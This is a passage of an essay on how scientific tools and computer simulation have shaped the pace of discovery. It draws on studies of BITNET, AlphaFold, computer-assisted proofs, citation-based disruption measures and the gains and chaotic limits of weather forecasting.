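Tools also lead to other tools. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, studied the ten tools that scientists used most often to make Nobel-winning discoveries, and found that their inventors were usually trying to get past the limits of an older tool. In 1924 Theodor Svedberg developed an ultra-fast centrifuge because the microscopes of the day could not measure very small particles. The centrifuge was poor at separating proteins, so his student Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules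 by moving them through a fluid with an electric field. This resembles the simulation loop, though each turn took several years. Money was seldom the obstacle, since six of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence built the first working model of his particle accelerator for about $25 in 1929.

### What prize lists leave out

Prizes are a convenient but biased way to identify important discoveries. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) notes that the Nobel Prize in Physics cannot go to the dead, to institutions or to more than three people. It therefore under-represents work by large teams. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Committees also tend to wait until a discovery is well established, which favours a tool that thousands of laboratories use over a theory that nobody can test yet. Stephen Hawking never won for predicting that black holes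 emit radiation, because astronomers have not observed it. Lists of winners also omit tools that worked well but led to no major discovery.

More basically, prizes are a poor measure of the rate of discovery because each one can honour at most two contributions. The number of prize-winning discoveries a year would hardly change if physics became ten times faster.

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, studied papers rather than prizes. They trained a program to recognise papers whose main contribution is a new method, and applied it to more than 3 million papers from 1980 to 2019. The share of methods papers doubled, from about 20% to 40%. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, it rose by 0.11 percentage points a year until 1988 and then by 3.42 points a year until 1991, around when personal computers became affordable for laboratories. This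 shows that scientists put more of their effort into tools, but not that they discovered more as a result. The share would also have doubled if they had published the same number of methods papers and far fewer of other kinds.

### BITNET and the effect of cheap communication

Economists can better judge whether a tool caused a change when it reaches different places at different times. BITNET, an early computer network for universities, spread this way. It started with the City University of New York and Yale in 1981, and offered e-mail and file transfer.

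In *Restructuring Research* (2006), Agrawal and Goldfarb studied 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals. Three of the universities had BITNET in 1981, 66 in 1984 and 225 in 1990. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs, they recorded whether researchers at the two universities had written a paper together in a given year. They then compared how collaboration changed in pairs where both universities had joined the network with how it changed in pairs where at least one had not. This difference-in-differences design removes lasting differences between pairs, as well as trends that affect every pair.

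Collaboration between two universities rose by about 40% once both had joined the network. It did not rise when only one had joined, or in the years before they joined, so it is unlikely that ambitious universities were simply doing more of everything. The increase was from a low base, as an average pair had about a 1 in 750 chance of publishing together in any year. The largest increase, 133%, was between top-ranked and middle-ranked universities, especially those close to each other. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide up the work, for example by sending data from an expensive laboratory to colleagues elsewhere for analysis.

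Total publications increased only at middle-ranked universities. But the seven journals printed roughly the same number of papers throughout the period, so one university could publish more in them only if another published less. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether BITNET made research more productive overall.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, could address that question because they followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 institutions between 1969 and 1993, rather than following journals. On average, access to BITNET did not significantly change how many papers a scientist published. However, women published 13% more, and scientists at universities ranked 26th to 50th published 17% more. Scientists at the top 25 universities published no more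 papers, but their papers appeared in journals with an 11% higher average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal).

The later journal article, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covers 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and reports a positive average effect. That effect appears or disappears with the choice of sample, so it is not a firm result. The differences between groups are more robust. According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis, where two of the economists worked, the article found that BITNET raised publications by 18% at the lowest-ranked institutions relative to the highest-ranked ones, and by 12% for women relative to men. The network seems to have most helped scientists who had few specialists nearby or found it hard to travel.

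Patents measure new results a little more directly than papers do. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly in new teams and in areas close to science. Corporate inventors without university connections did not, which suggests that the network itself caused the increase. Easier communication therefore probably led to some inventions that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

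### What biologists did after AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best-studied case of an AI tool in science. In July 2021, AlphaFold 2 made hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures available, when biologists had worked out only about 130,000 different structures by experiment in half a century. Because the experiments are slow and expensive, it was natural to expect that biologists would do fewer of them.

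*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that biologists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's predictions became available. They were using the predictions to help with the experiments. When X-rays scatter off a protein crystal, detectors record how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and biologists need both to calculate the structure. A similar known structure can supply the missing information, and now a prediction can too. By January 2023, about 850 experimental structures had accompanying papers that used AlphaFold, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024).

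Hill and Stein also studied AlphaFold's effect on later steps in research. They compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins whose structures were already known, which gained little from a prediction. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Early-stage drug research showed no such shift in three years, although the data are noisy. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists need to do more basic research on the proteins with newly predicted structures before drug developers can use them.

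Research on one topic can increase relative to another without any increase in total research. Suppose biologists write 100 papers a year on each of two groups of proteins, then shift ten papers from the second group to the first. The first group now gets 110 papers and the second gets 90, so research on the first has risen by 22% relative to the second, but the total is still 200. Hill and Stein describe their result as a change in the direction of research, and it does not show that the total increased.

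The same caution applies to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), which measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence throughout, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins that biologists had already solved rose by 64%. These figures are compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total if biologists moved experiments away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that biologists solved for the first time tended to be closer relatives of those already solved.

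Other studies disagree about whether AlphaFold led biologists to study new kinds of proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), with support from AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind, analysed 5 million publications, patents and structures. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel structures, and that these were more likely to be unlike known ones.

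The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. The Innovation Growth Lab compared AlphaFold users with non-users. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and statistical matching can remove such differences only to the extent that the data record them. Sun and colleagues compared the whole field before and after 2021, so other changes at that time could have affected their result. Mohnen and Gans addressed both problems by comparing proteins within the same years, though well-predicted proteins differ from others in ways they can only partly adjust for. Their study is probably the best evidence on where researchers directed their experiments.

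AlphaFold learned from experimental structures, and its successors will learn from the structures that biologists determine now. Mohnen and Gans found more structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, but fewer from unexplored families. If they are right, later systems may improve on familiar proteins but stay weak on unfamiliar ones. A laboratory has little reason to prevent this, because it would bear the cost of determining the structure of a protein from an unexplored family, while everyone who uses the later system would benefit.

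### Computers in mathematics

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1852. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of fewer than 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, which proved that no counterexample exists.

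Alfred Kempe had used a simple version of the strategy in a faulty proof in 1879, and Heinrich Heesch had worked on a computer version in the 1960s. The computer made the strategy workable by checking far more cases than a person could. Its use also led to a long argument about whether a proof that nobody can read in full is a proof. Georges Gonthier settled the matter for most people in 2005, when he completed a formal proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq.

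Computer algebra, in which a program manipulates symbols as well as numbers, produced some of the largest speed-ups of any research tool. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Charles Delaunay spent ten years deriving a formula for the position of the Moon and another ten checking it. In 1970 three researchers at Boeing repeated the derivation in about 20 hours of computer time and found only three errors. The particle physicist Martinus Veltman wrote one of the first computer algebra programs in 1963 and later used it to check Gerard 't Hooft's calculations on the theory of the weak nuclear force, for which the two shared a Nobel Prize.

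Mathematicians also used computers to find evidence for new conjectures. In the early 1960s, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer chose to count solutions to the equations of elliptic curves, and used a computer in Cambridge to do the counting. They noticed a pattern in the counts, which led to one of the most famous conjectures in number theory.

Proof assistants, by contrast, slowed mathematicians down for most of their history. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent years checking it and said they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took until 2014. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help formalising one of his own theorems, which he was not sure of, and a group of volunteers took about a year and a half to do it. Formalisation gave mathematicians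 certainty, and Scholze said it also helped him understand his own argument better, but it took so much work that few others did the same.

Showing that computers changed which problems mathematicians attempted is much easier than showing that they raised the rate of discovery. Without computers, nobody would seriously have tried a proof with thousands of cases. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem about colouring whole numbers, and their proof filled 200 terabytes. Computers did little for most of pure mathematics, where the difficulty lay in finding the right concept. They also spread gradually and alongside many other changes, so economists cannot easily repeat the BITNET comparison for computers.

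### The decline in disruptive papers

If better tools speed up discovery, the past 80 years should have been a golden age. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk seemed to find the reverse in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, which *Nature* published in 2023. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index based on citations in the five years after publication:

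disruption = (f − b) / (f + b + r)

Here f is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and r is the number that cite only the references. If f is 60 and b and r are both 20, the score is 0.4. A paper scores close to 1 if it makes its predecessors irrelevant and close to −1 if everybody cites it together with them. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

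Critics object mainly to the measurement. A paper with no recorded references scores 1, because the database cannot show later papers citing its references. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that many such papers, especially old ones, do have references that the database lacks, and that excluding these papers removes most of the decline. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they adjust for this. Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have also grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite a paper's predecessors for reasons unrelated to that paper's content.

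The index can also give a low score to a successful tool. In 1965 Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham published a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and solids. The method became one of the most widely used in chemistry and contributed to Kohn's Nobel Prize. Park and colleagues' index gives the paper −0.22, because papers that cite it often also cite earlier work.

Even if the decline is real, discovery may not have slowed down. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers a year stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. By that measure, the rate of discovery was flat but each discovery took more papers, much as research productivity fell in Bloom and colleagues' data. Better tools may have offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries, in which case science would have slowed down without them. The citation data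 are consistent with this, but also with the tools having made little difference.

### From tools to systems that propose ideas

Researchers have tried to automate discovery since the 1970s. BACON, an early program, searched tables of measurements for simple numerical laws. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) classes it as an auxiliary tool because people wrote all the rules it followed. Jedlička argues that current AI systems can do so much of the research that a scientist may only have to set the objective and supervise, and that it is becoming hard to say whether such a system is a tool, a collaborator or a discoverer.

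The history of earlier research tools is a reasonable guide to AI that does the same work. An AI system that carries out long calculations is a successor to computer algebra, and will probably make a large difference to some problems and none to others. One that predicts the properties of materials is like AlphaFold, so laboratories may well run as many experiments as before but choose different ones.

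This history is a poor guide to what would happen if AI also chose the research problems. Biologists decided which proteins to study after AlphaFold, and their drift towards familiar ones reflects their costs and careers. An AI system would have no career to protect, so it could start with the least familiar proteins. It could also favour familiar ones more than biologists do, because it would have learned what is interesting from their papers. It is also unclear how much AI would speed up the invention of tools. Tiselius took six years to work out, without AI, that Svedberg's centrifuge was bad at separating proteins and that electrophoresis was an alternative.

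## What seventy years of computer simulation show

Physicists have run simulations on electronic computers since the late 1940s, long enough to test the simulation loop against the historical record. Some of these simulations led to new ideas, and other ideas made simulation much faster. In a few cases researchers completed the whole loop, which took them decades. The best measurements come from weather forecasting, because forecasters compare their simulations with the actual weather every day.

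### Solitons from a chain of springs

In the mid-1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam used MANIAC, an early computer at Los Alamos, to test a basic belief of statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts. If such a system starts vibrating in one simple pattern, its energy should eventually spread equally among all the patterns. According to *The Symmetries of Solitons*, Fermi thought he had already proved this.

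They simulated a line of masses joined by springs, 32 or 64 of them in different runs. With x_i as the displacement of mass i, and suitable units, the program solved

acceleration of mass i = (x_{i+1} − 2x_i + x_{i−1}) + α[(x_{i+1} − x_i)² − (x_i − x_{i−1})²]

The first bracket describes ordinary springs, whose force is proportional to how far they stretch. With only that term, each pattern of vibration keeps its energy forever. The term with α makes the force depart slightly from that proportion, which lets the patterns exchange energy. Mary Tsingou wrote the program, which was difficult on such a limited machine. The report credited her with part of the work but did not list her as an author. In *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady*, Dauxois (2008) called on physicists to add her name to the problem.

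The energy began in the longest wave and moved into a few others. Then nearly all of it returned to the longest wave. Ulam recalled that even Fermi had expected something entirely different. In longer runs, Tsingou and James Tuck found that the returns became less complete for a while and then more complete again, as *Dispersive Fractalization in Linear and Nonlinear Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Lattices* (2020) recounts.

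An explanation took ten years, partly for reasons unrelated to physics. Fermi died before he could approve the report, so Pasta and Ulam did not publish it, and only a limited number of researchers received copies (*Characterization of thermalized Fermi-Pasta-Ulam chains* (2007) tells the story). In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal treated the chain as a continuous string, which led them to the Korteweg–de Vries equation:

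∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + δ² ∂³u/∂x³ = 0

Here u is the height of a wave and δ sets how strongly it spreads. The second term makes tall parts of the wave travel faster, so the wave steepens, and the third term spreads it out. The two effects cancel in a pulse of the right shape, so the pulse keeps its form. Zabusky and Kruskal simulated a smooth wave and saw it break up into a train of such pulses, which they named solitons. *Nonlinear excitations* describes how tall solitons ran into shorter ones and came out virtually unchanged in size and shape. Because solitons survive collisions, they can return almost to their original arrangement, which is why the energy in the chain of springs came back.

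Physicists have since found solitons in many systems, including light in optical fibres. The engineer John Scott Russell had already seen a soliton in a canal in 1834, and Diederik Korteweg and Gustav de Vries had published their equation in 1895, but the 1965 simulation gave people a reason to look at both again. Solitons also gave programmers exact solutions against which to verify their solvers, but they seem to have done little to make solvers faster, so the idea that came from simulation mostly did not lead to better simulation.

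### Chaos from a weather model

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz got further around the loop of better simulation. In 1961 he was running a weather model with twelve variables and wanted to repeat part of a run. He typed in numbers from a printout, which showed only three decimal places, although the computer worked with six. The new run followed the old one at first. Then the difference doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other.

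Lorenz looked for the simplest equations that behave this way, and in 1963 published three, a very reduced description of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

The variable x measures how fast the fluid circulates, y and z describe how temperature varies within it, and σ, ρ and β are constants. The equations contain no randomness, but for some values of the constants the solution is chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that any error in the starting values, however small, grows until the forecast is useless. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) point out in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that Henri Poincaré had recognised early in the twentieth century that small disturbances could have such effects. Without a computer, though, it was hard to see what the solutions looked like.

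Chaos theory then changed how meteorologists simulate the weather. Because nobody can know the starting conditions exactly, a single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble of many simulations from slightly different starting points and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. The main European and American centres made ensembles part of their regular forecasts at the end of 1992. The loop from Lorenz's paper to routine ensembles took almost thirty years, largely because an ensemble needs 50 to 100 times as much computing as one forecast.

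Neither discovery needed an accurate simulation. Fermi's group used a few dozen masses, and Lorenz's final model had three variables. Lorenz (1975) called the first models that gave estimates of error growth "very crude", but noted that they represented the most important process, the transport of air by wind, fairly well. These cases are good evidence that simulations can lead to ideas, but not that better simulations lead to better ideas. They are also two of the most famous successes in the field, and nobody has counted the simulations from the same years that led to no discovery.

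### Three ideas that made simulation cheaper

Ulam also helped invent the Monte Carlo method. In 1946, while recovering from an illness, he wondered how often a game of solitaire can be won. The calculation was too hard, but he could estimate the answer by playing a hundred games and counting the wins. He and John von Neumann applied the same approach to neutrons in a nuclear weapon, following each simulated neutron through randomly generated collisions.

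With N random samples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times the samples. This rate does not depend on the number of variables. By contrast, a grid with ten points for each variable needs 1,000 points for one particle in three dimensions and 10^30 for ten particles, which is more than any computer could hold. The Metropolis algorithm, a version of random sampling from 1953, concentrates on the likely arrangements of a system. The program moves a particle at random and keeps the move if it lowers the energy. If the move raises the energy by ΔE, the program keeps it with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

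The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, speeds up a single calculation that appears in a great many programs. A Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. For N measurements x_0 to x_{N−1}, the strength of wave number k is

X_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

The direct method adds N terms for each of N waves, so it takes about N² steps. Cooley and Tukey split the measurements into the even-numbered and the odd-numbered ones, transformed each half separately and combined the results in about N steps. Each half can be split again in the same way, about log₂N times in all, so the total is about N log₂N steps. For a million measurements, that means about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, or 50,000 times fewer.

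The physicist Richard Garwin pushed for the development of the fast Fourier transform because he wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests in seismic recordings. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found essentially the same method in 1805, but it was of limited use with only pen and paper. Weather modellers adopted it soon after 1965. Some of their models store wind and temperature as sums of waves, which makes rates of change easy to calculate, and convert them to values on a grid and back at every time step. Without a fast transform, these conversions would take too much computing time.

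Density functional theory made a similar difference in chemistry. In quantum mechanics, a full description of ten electrons depends on 30 coordinates, which again requires 10^30 points on a coarse grid. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of the electrons depends only on their density, which has three coordinates however many electrons there are. Kohn and Sham's 1965 method puts this into practice by writing the energy as

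E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + J[n] + E_xc[n]

where n is the density, T the energy of motion of imaginary electrons that ignore one another, V their attraction to the nuclei and J their ordinary electrical repulsion. The last term contains everything else, and nobody knows its exact form. A program guesses a density, works out the forces on the electrons, solves for a new density and repeats until it stops changing.

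Better versions of the last term came partly from simulation. In 1980 David Ceperley and Berni Alder used the Monte Carlo method to compute the energy of a uniform gas of electrons very accurately, and other physicists fitted a formula to their results. That formula became a standard part of density functional programs, which now supply much of the data that AI systems for materials learn from. This is the clearest example of simulation improving simulation, though it came 34 years after Ulam's solitaire. Most chemists did not adopt density functional theory until about 1990, when further improvements to the last term made the theory accurate enough for molecules.

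Like the tools in the previous section, these ideas had a value that depended on what else was available. Gauss's algorithm became valuable only 160 years later, with computers. Ulam thought of Monte Carlo just as the first electronic computer came into use. AI could produce numerical methods much faster than mathematicians have, but some may not be useful until the necessary hardware or data exists.

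### One day per decade

Scientists made the first computer weather forecasts in 1950, for days that had already passed. The first real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. Since about 1980, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has tracked its accuracy in the same way, by comparing the predicted and actual heights at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The score is the correlation between the two heights after subtracting the average for the time of year from each. Forecasts that score above 60% are useful, and those above 80% are highly accurate.

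Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade. For example, a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *Advances in weather prediction* (Alley, Emanuel and Zhang, 2019) reports that a modern five-day forecast is as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, the same rate of improvement over four decades. *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (ThatsMaths, 2020) makes a similar comparison between one-week forecasts and the three-day forecasts of 1980. Alley and colleagues also report that 72-hour predictions of hurricane tracks are now more accurate than the 24-hour predictions of 40 years earlier.

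Computing power at the forecasting centres grew about tenfold every five years over the same period. Users got an extra day of forecast every ten years, so each extra day came with a 100-fold increase in computing. The gain was steady only because computing grew exponentially. In the terms of the economic models, research productivity in forecasting fell.

Bauer and colleagues describe these improvements as a steady accumulation, with few breakthroughs in fundamental physics. Unlike most scientists, forecasters find out every day, all over the world, whether their simulation was right, so they can test each proposed change against thousands of outcomes.

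### What produced the extra days

Apart from faster computers, forecasters had better observations, better physics in their models and better data assimilation. Data assimilation is how they combine observations with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Suppose the last forecast puts the temperature somewhere at 10 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. The best estimate weights each by one over its error squared:

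(10 × 1/4 + 13 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 12.4 °C

If the two errors are independent, the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.9 °C, smaller than that of either source. If a better model reduces the forecast's error to 1 °C, the combined error falls to 0.7 °C with the same thermometer. A weather centre combines forecasts and observations in this way for the whole atmosphere at once, using about 10 million observations a day. Since 1997, ECMWF has used a system called 4D-Var, which adjusts the starting state until a simulation of the next several hours fits the observations from those hours. The system took more than ten years to develop.

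The contributions to this gain are hard to separate because a better model improves the starting conditions for the next forecast and also lets the system use observations it previously could not. Bauer and colleagues therefore consider them interdependent. This cycle is a small simulation loop that runs several times a day.

Researchers have nevertheless tried to separate the causes with a simple equation for how the average forecast error E grows, which slides from ECMWF (2014) set out:

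dE/dt = (aE + S)(1 − E/E∞)

The rate a describes how fast the atmosphere amplifies existing errors. S describes the errors the model itself adds, so the error E grows even from perfect starting conditions. E∞ is the level at which the forecast is no better than a random day's weather. Researchers can fit the equation to forecasts from different years to see whether the starting error or S has fallen.

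*Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) examines what improved 30 years of forecasts. To isolate the effect of observations, it also uses forecasts made with a fixed model and assimilation system, so that only the number of observations changed. It attributes most of the gain to the model, with a large contribution around 2000 from better starting conditions and a smaller one from additional observations. A later summary of this line of work, *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019), describes the contributions of the model and the starting conditions as similar. Nearly all the fixed-system data come from years that already had satellites, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of having satellites at all.

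A direct experiment suggests that starting conditions matter more. Magnusson and colleagues ran an American model from both the American and the European starting conditions, every fifth day for a year. Five to seven days ahead, its forecasts were about as good as the European model's when it started from the European conditions, and clearly worse when it started from the American ones. However, this explains the difference between two centres in 2016, and the improvement since 1980 may have had different causes.

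A single failure can also show where the bottleneck is. In February 2014 ECMWF's six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Its scientists traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations, a gap that more computing would not have filled. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to what actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half.

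Between 1997 and 2001, ECMWF's average one-day forecast error fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the southern. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) adds up the improvements that ECMWF measured when it tested each change before introducing it. The sum matches the actual fall almost exactly, which rules out a run of easily forecast weather as the explanation. The rapid improvement began with the introduction of 4D-Var, three years before the main increase in the model's horizontal resolution. But 4D-Var also needed a faster computer, because it requires about 100 passes through the calculation.

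Reconstructions of past weather offer another check, because they hold the weather constant. ECMWF's newer reconstruction, ERA5, had ten more years of model development than its predecessor, a 31-kilometre grid instead of a 79-kilometre one, and more data. Its forecasts of the same past days stayed accurate up to one day further ahead, according to Hersbach (2020), so ten years of work again added about a day.

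### Exponential computing for steady gains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, asked how much computing power contributed to performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. For each field, they collected data on performance and the computing power used, then fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power.

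| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation accounted for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In every field, steady gains required exponentially growing computing power. The American weather service's error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The fitted trend implies that cutting the error by another 1 °F would take 1,000 times as much computing power.

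Computing power is the only explanatory variable in these fits, so the percentages also include the effects of anything else that improved at the same time. Satellites, data assimilation and computers all improved from the 1970s on, and a line fitted to satellites alone might do nearly as well. Thompson and colleagues accept part of this point, since they count the algorithms needed to use the extra computing as part of its contribution. They defend the causal claim by noting that weather centres test whether longer runs give better forecasts before buying new machines. Such tests show that computing helps, but not that it produced 94% of the progress.

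In chess, computing accounts for 88% of the variation in the data, yet better algorithms could evidently replace a great deal of hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that ran a modern chess program on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. The program would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with vastly more computing power. The protein result depends on only five systems, among them AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which also differed in design. The oil result covers only BP, because the data for the other three companies were too sparse or unreliable, and the fit first removes the trend over time.

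The link between exponential growth in computing and steady gains in performance is better established than the percentages, but its meaning depends on how performance is measured. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of winning. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by four, so the returns to computing look much better when measured in odds. Temperature error is not measured on a logarithmic scale, so the same explanation does not apply to it. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so the number of days that a forecast stays useful rises only with the logarithm of its initial accuracy.

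### The limit set by chaos

If errors double every D days, a starting error E₀ reaches the largest tolerable error E_max after

T = D × log₂(E_max / E₀)

Lorenz's accident in 1961 fits this well. Rounding 0.506127 to 0.506 produced an error of about 0.0001. That error must double 13 times to reach about 1, and at four days per doubling this takes 52 days, into the second month.

For the real atmosphere, Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, ran leading weather models several times from almost identical starting conditions. They put the useful range of forecasts of day-to-day weather at about 10 days, and found that starting errors ten times smaller would add up to five. In the formula, this corresponds to a doubling time of about 1.5 days:

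- with E_max / E₀ = 100, T = 1.5 × 6.6 = 10 days
- with E_max / E₀ = 1,000, T = 1.5 × 10 = 15 days

At one day per decade, forecasters would need fifty years to gain those five days.

Better models can even make long-range forecasting harder. Simmons and Hollingsworth recall that forecasts for a few days ahead became much more accurate between 1981 and 1994, but the improved model also amplified small errors faster than earlier models, which had been too sluggish. Longer-range forecasts therefore improved less than expected.

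The formula puts no upper limit on the forecast range, because each tenfold reduction in the starting error adds another five days, however small the error already is. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than this because small features change faster than large ones. An error in the position of a thundercloud doubles within hours, while one in the position of a storm system takes days. Measuring ever smaller features would therefore extend the range by less and less.

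A scaling argument in slides from ECMWF (2017) makes this precise. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small features, and E(k) the energy of motion at that scale. An error takes a time of about

τ(k) = k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

to spread to features twice as large. In turbulence, E(k) is often proportional to k^(−5/3), which makes τ proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of a feature therefore multiplies τ by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The total time for an error to climb from the smallest features to the largest is a sum in which each term is 0.63 times the last. This is the same series as for a fading simulation loop, and it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.7 times the largest term, even if the smallest features are infinitely small. More generally, if E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), the sum stays finite whenever p is less than 3.

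Suppose the largest term is five days. The next table compares the horizon with the work of a solver that has to halve its grid spacing each time. Each halving multiplies the work by 16.

| Halvings of the smallest feature | Forecast horizon in days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 256 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 12.7 | about 1 million |
| no limit | 13.5 | infinite |

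The pattern does not depend on the five days, which are only an illustration. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder uses a simpler version, reposted by Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020), in which each refinement adds half as much time as the one before, so 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on approaches 10 days. Many people now call this finite horizon the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of Lorenz's three equations.

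The idea that the atmosphere has such a horizon is popular but not settled. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to the 1969 calculation is that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 spectrum. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) called it an open question whether the full equations of fluid flow have a finite horizon, although atmospheric simulations and real forecasts suggest that something close to one exists. The effect also appears in some weather conditions and not in others. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) used simplified models of turbulence to argue that the formula with a fixed doubling time is incomplete for flows with many scales.

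In practice, small features may not limit most forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in simulations of two winter storms, the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. If that is typical, better measurements of large weather systems would help more than tracking individual clouds. Alley and colleagues likewise think that the ultimate limit, which they put at roughly two weeks, does not yet strongly constrain forecasts. Forecasters can therefore still extend their range, including with AI weather models, but only by days.

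The limit applies to predicting the weather on a particular date, but a simulation can still get averages right, such as how much rain falls in a typical winter. Many uses of simulation, such as aircraft design and materials science, need only averages or stable states, so chaos restricts them much less.

### Whether a simulator can only return the physics put into it

In the 1960s the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that people who know all of a simulation's assumptions may still have no idea what they imply. Emily Parke later made much the same argument. It is a reply to sceptics of the simulation loop, who often object that a simulation cannot produce knowledge because its results follow from equations that somebody already knew.

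The chain of springs strongly supports Simon's reply. The program contained only Newton's laws and a formula for the springs, and Fermi understood both as well as anyone alive. He believed he had a proof of what they implied, but he was wrong. Lorenz's equations fit on one line, yet no one had foreseen what their solutions look like. Most of theoretical physics consists of working out the consequences of known equations, so on this evidence simulation can contribute to a large part of it.

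The objection is still correct about unknown laws. No run of Lorenz's model could have revealed a force that Lorenz had left out. Solitons and chaos were surprises about mathematics, and physicists learned from studying canals, optical fibres and the weather that both also describe nature.

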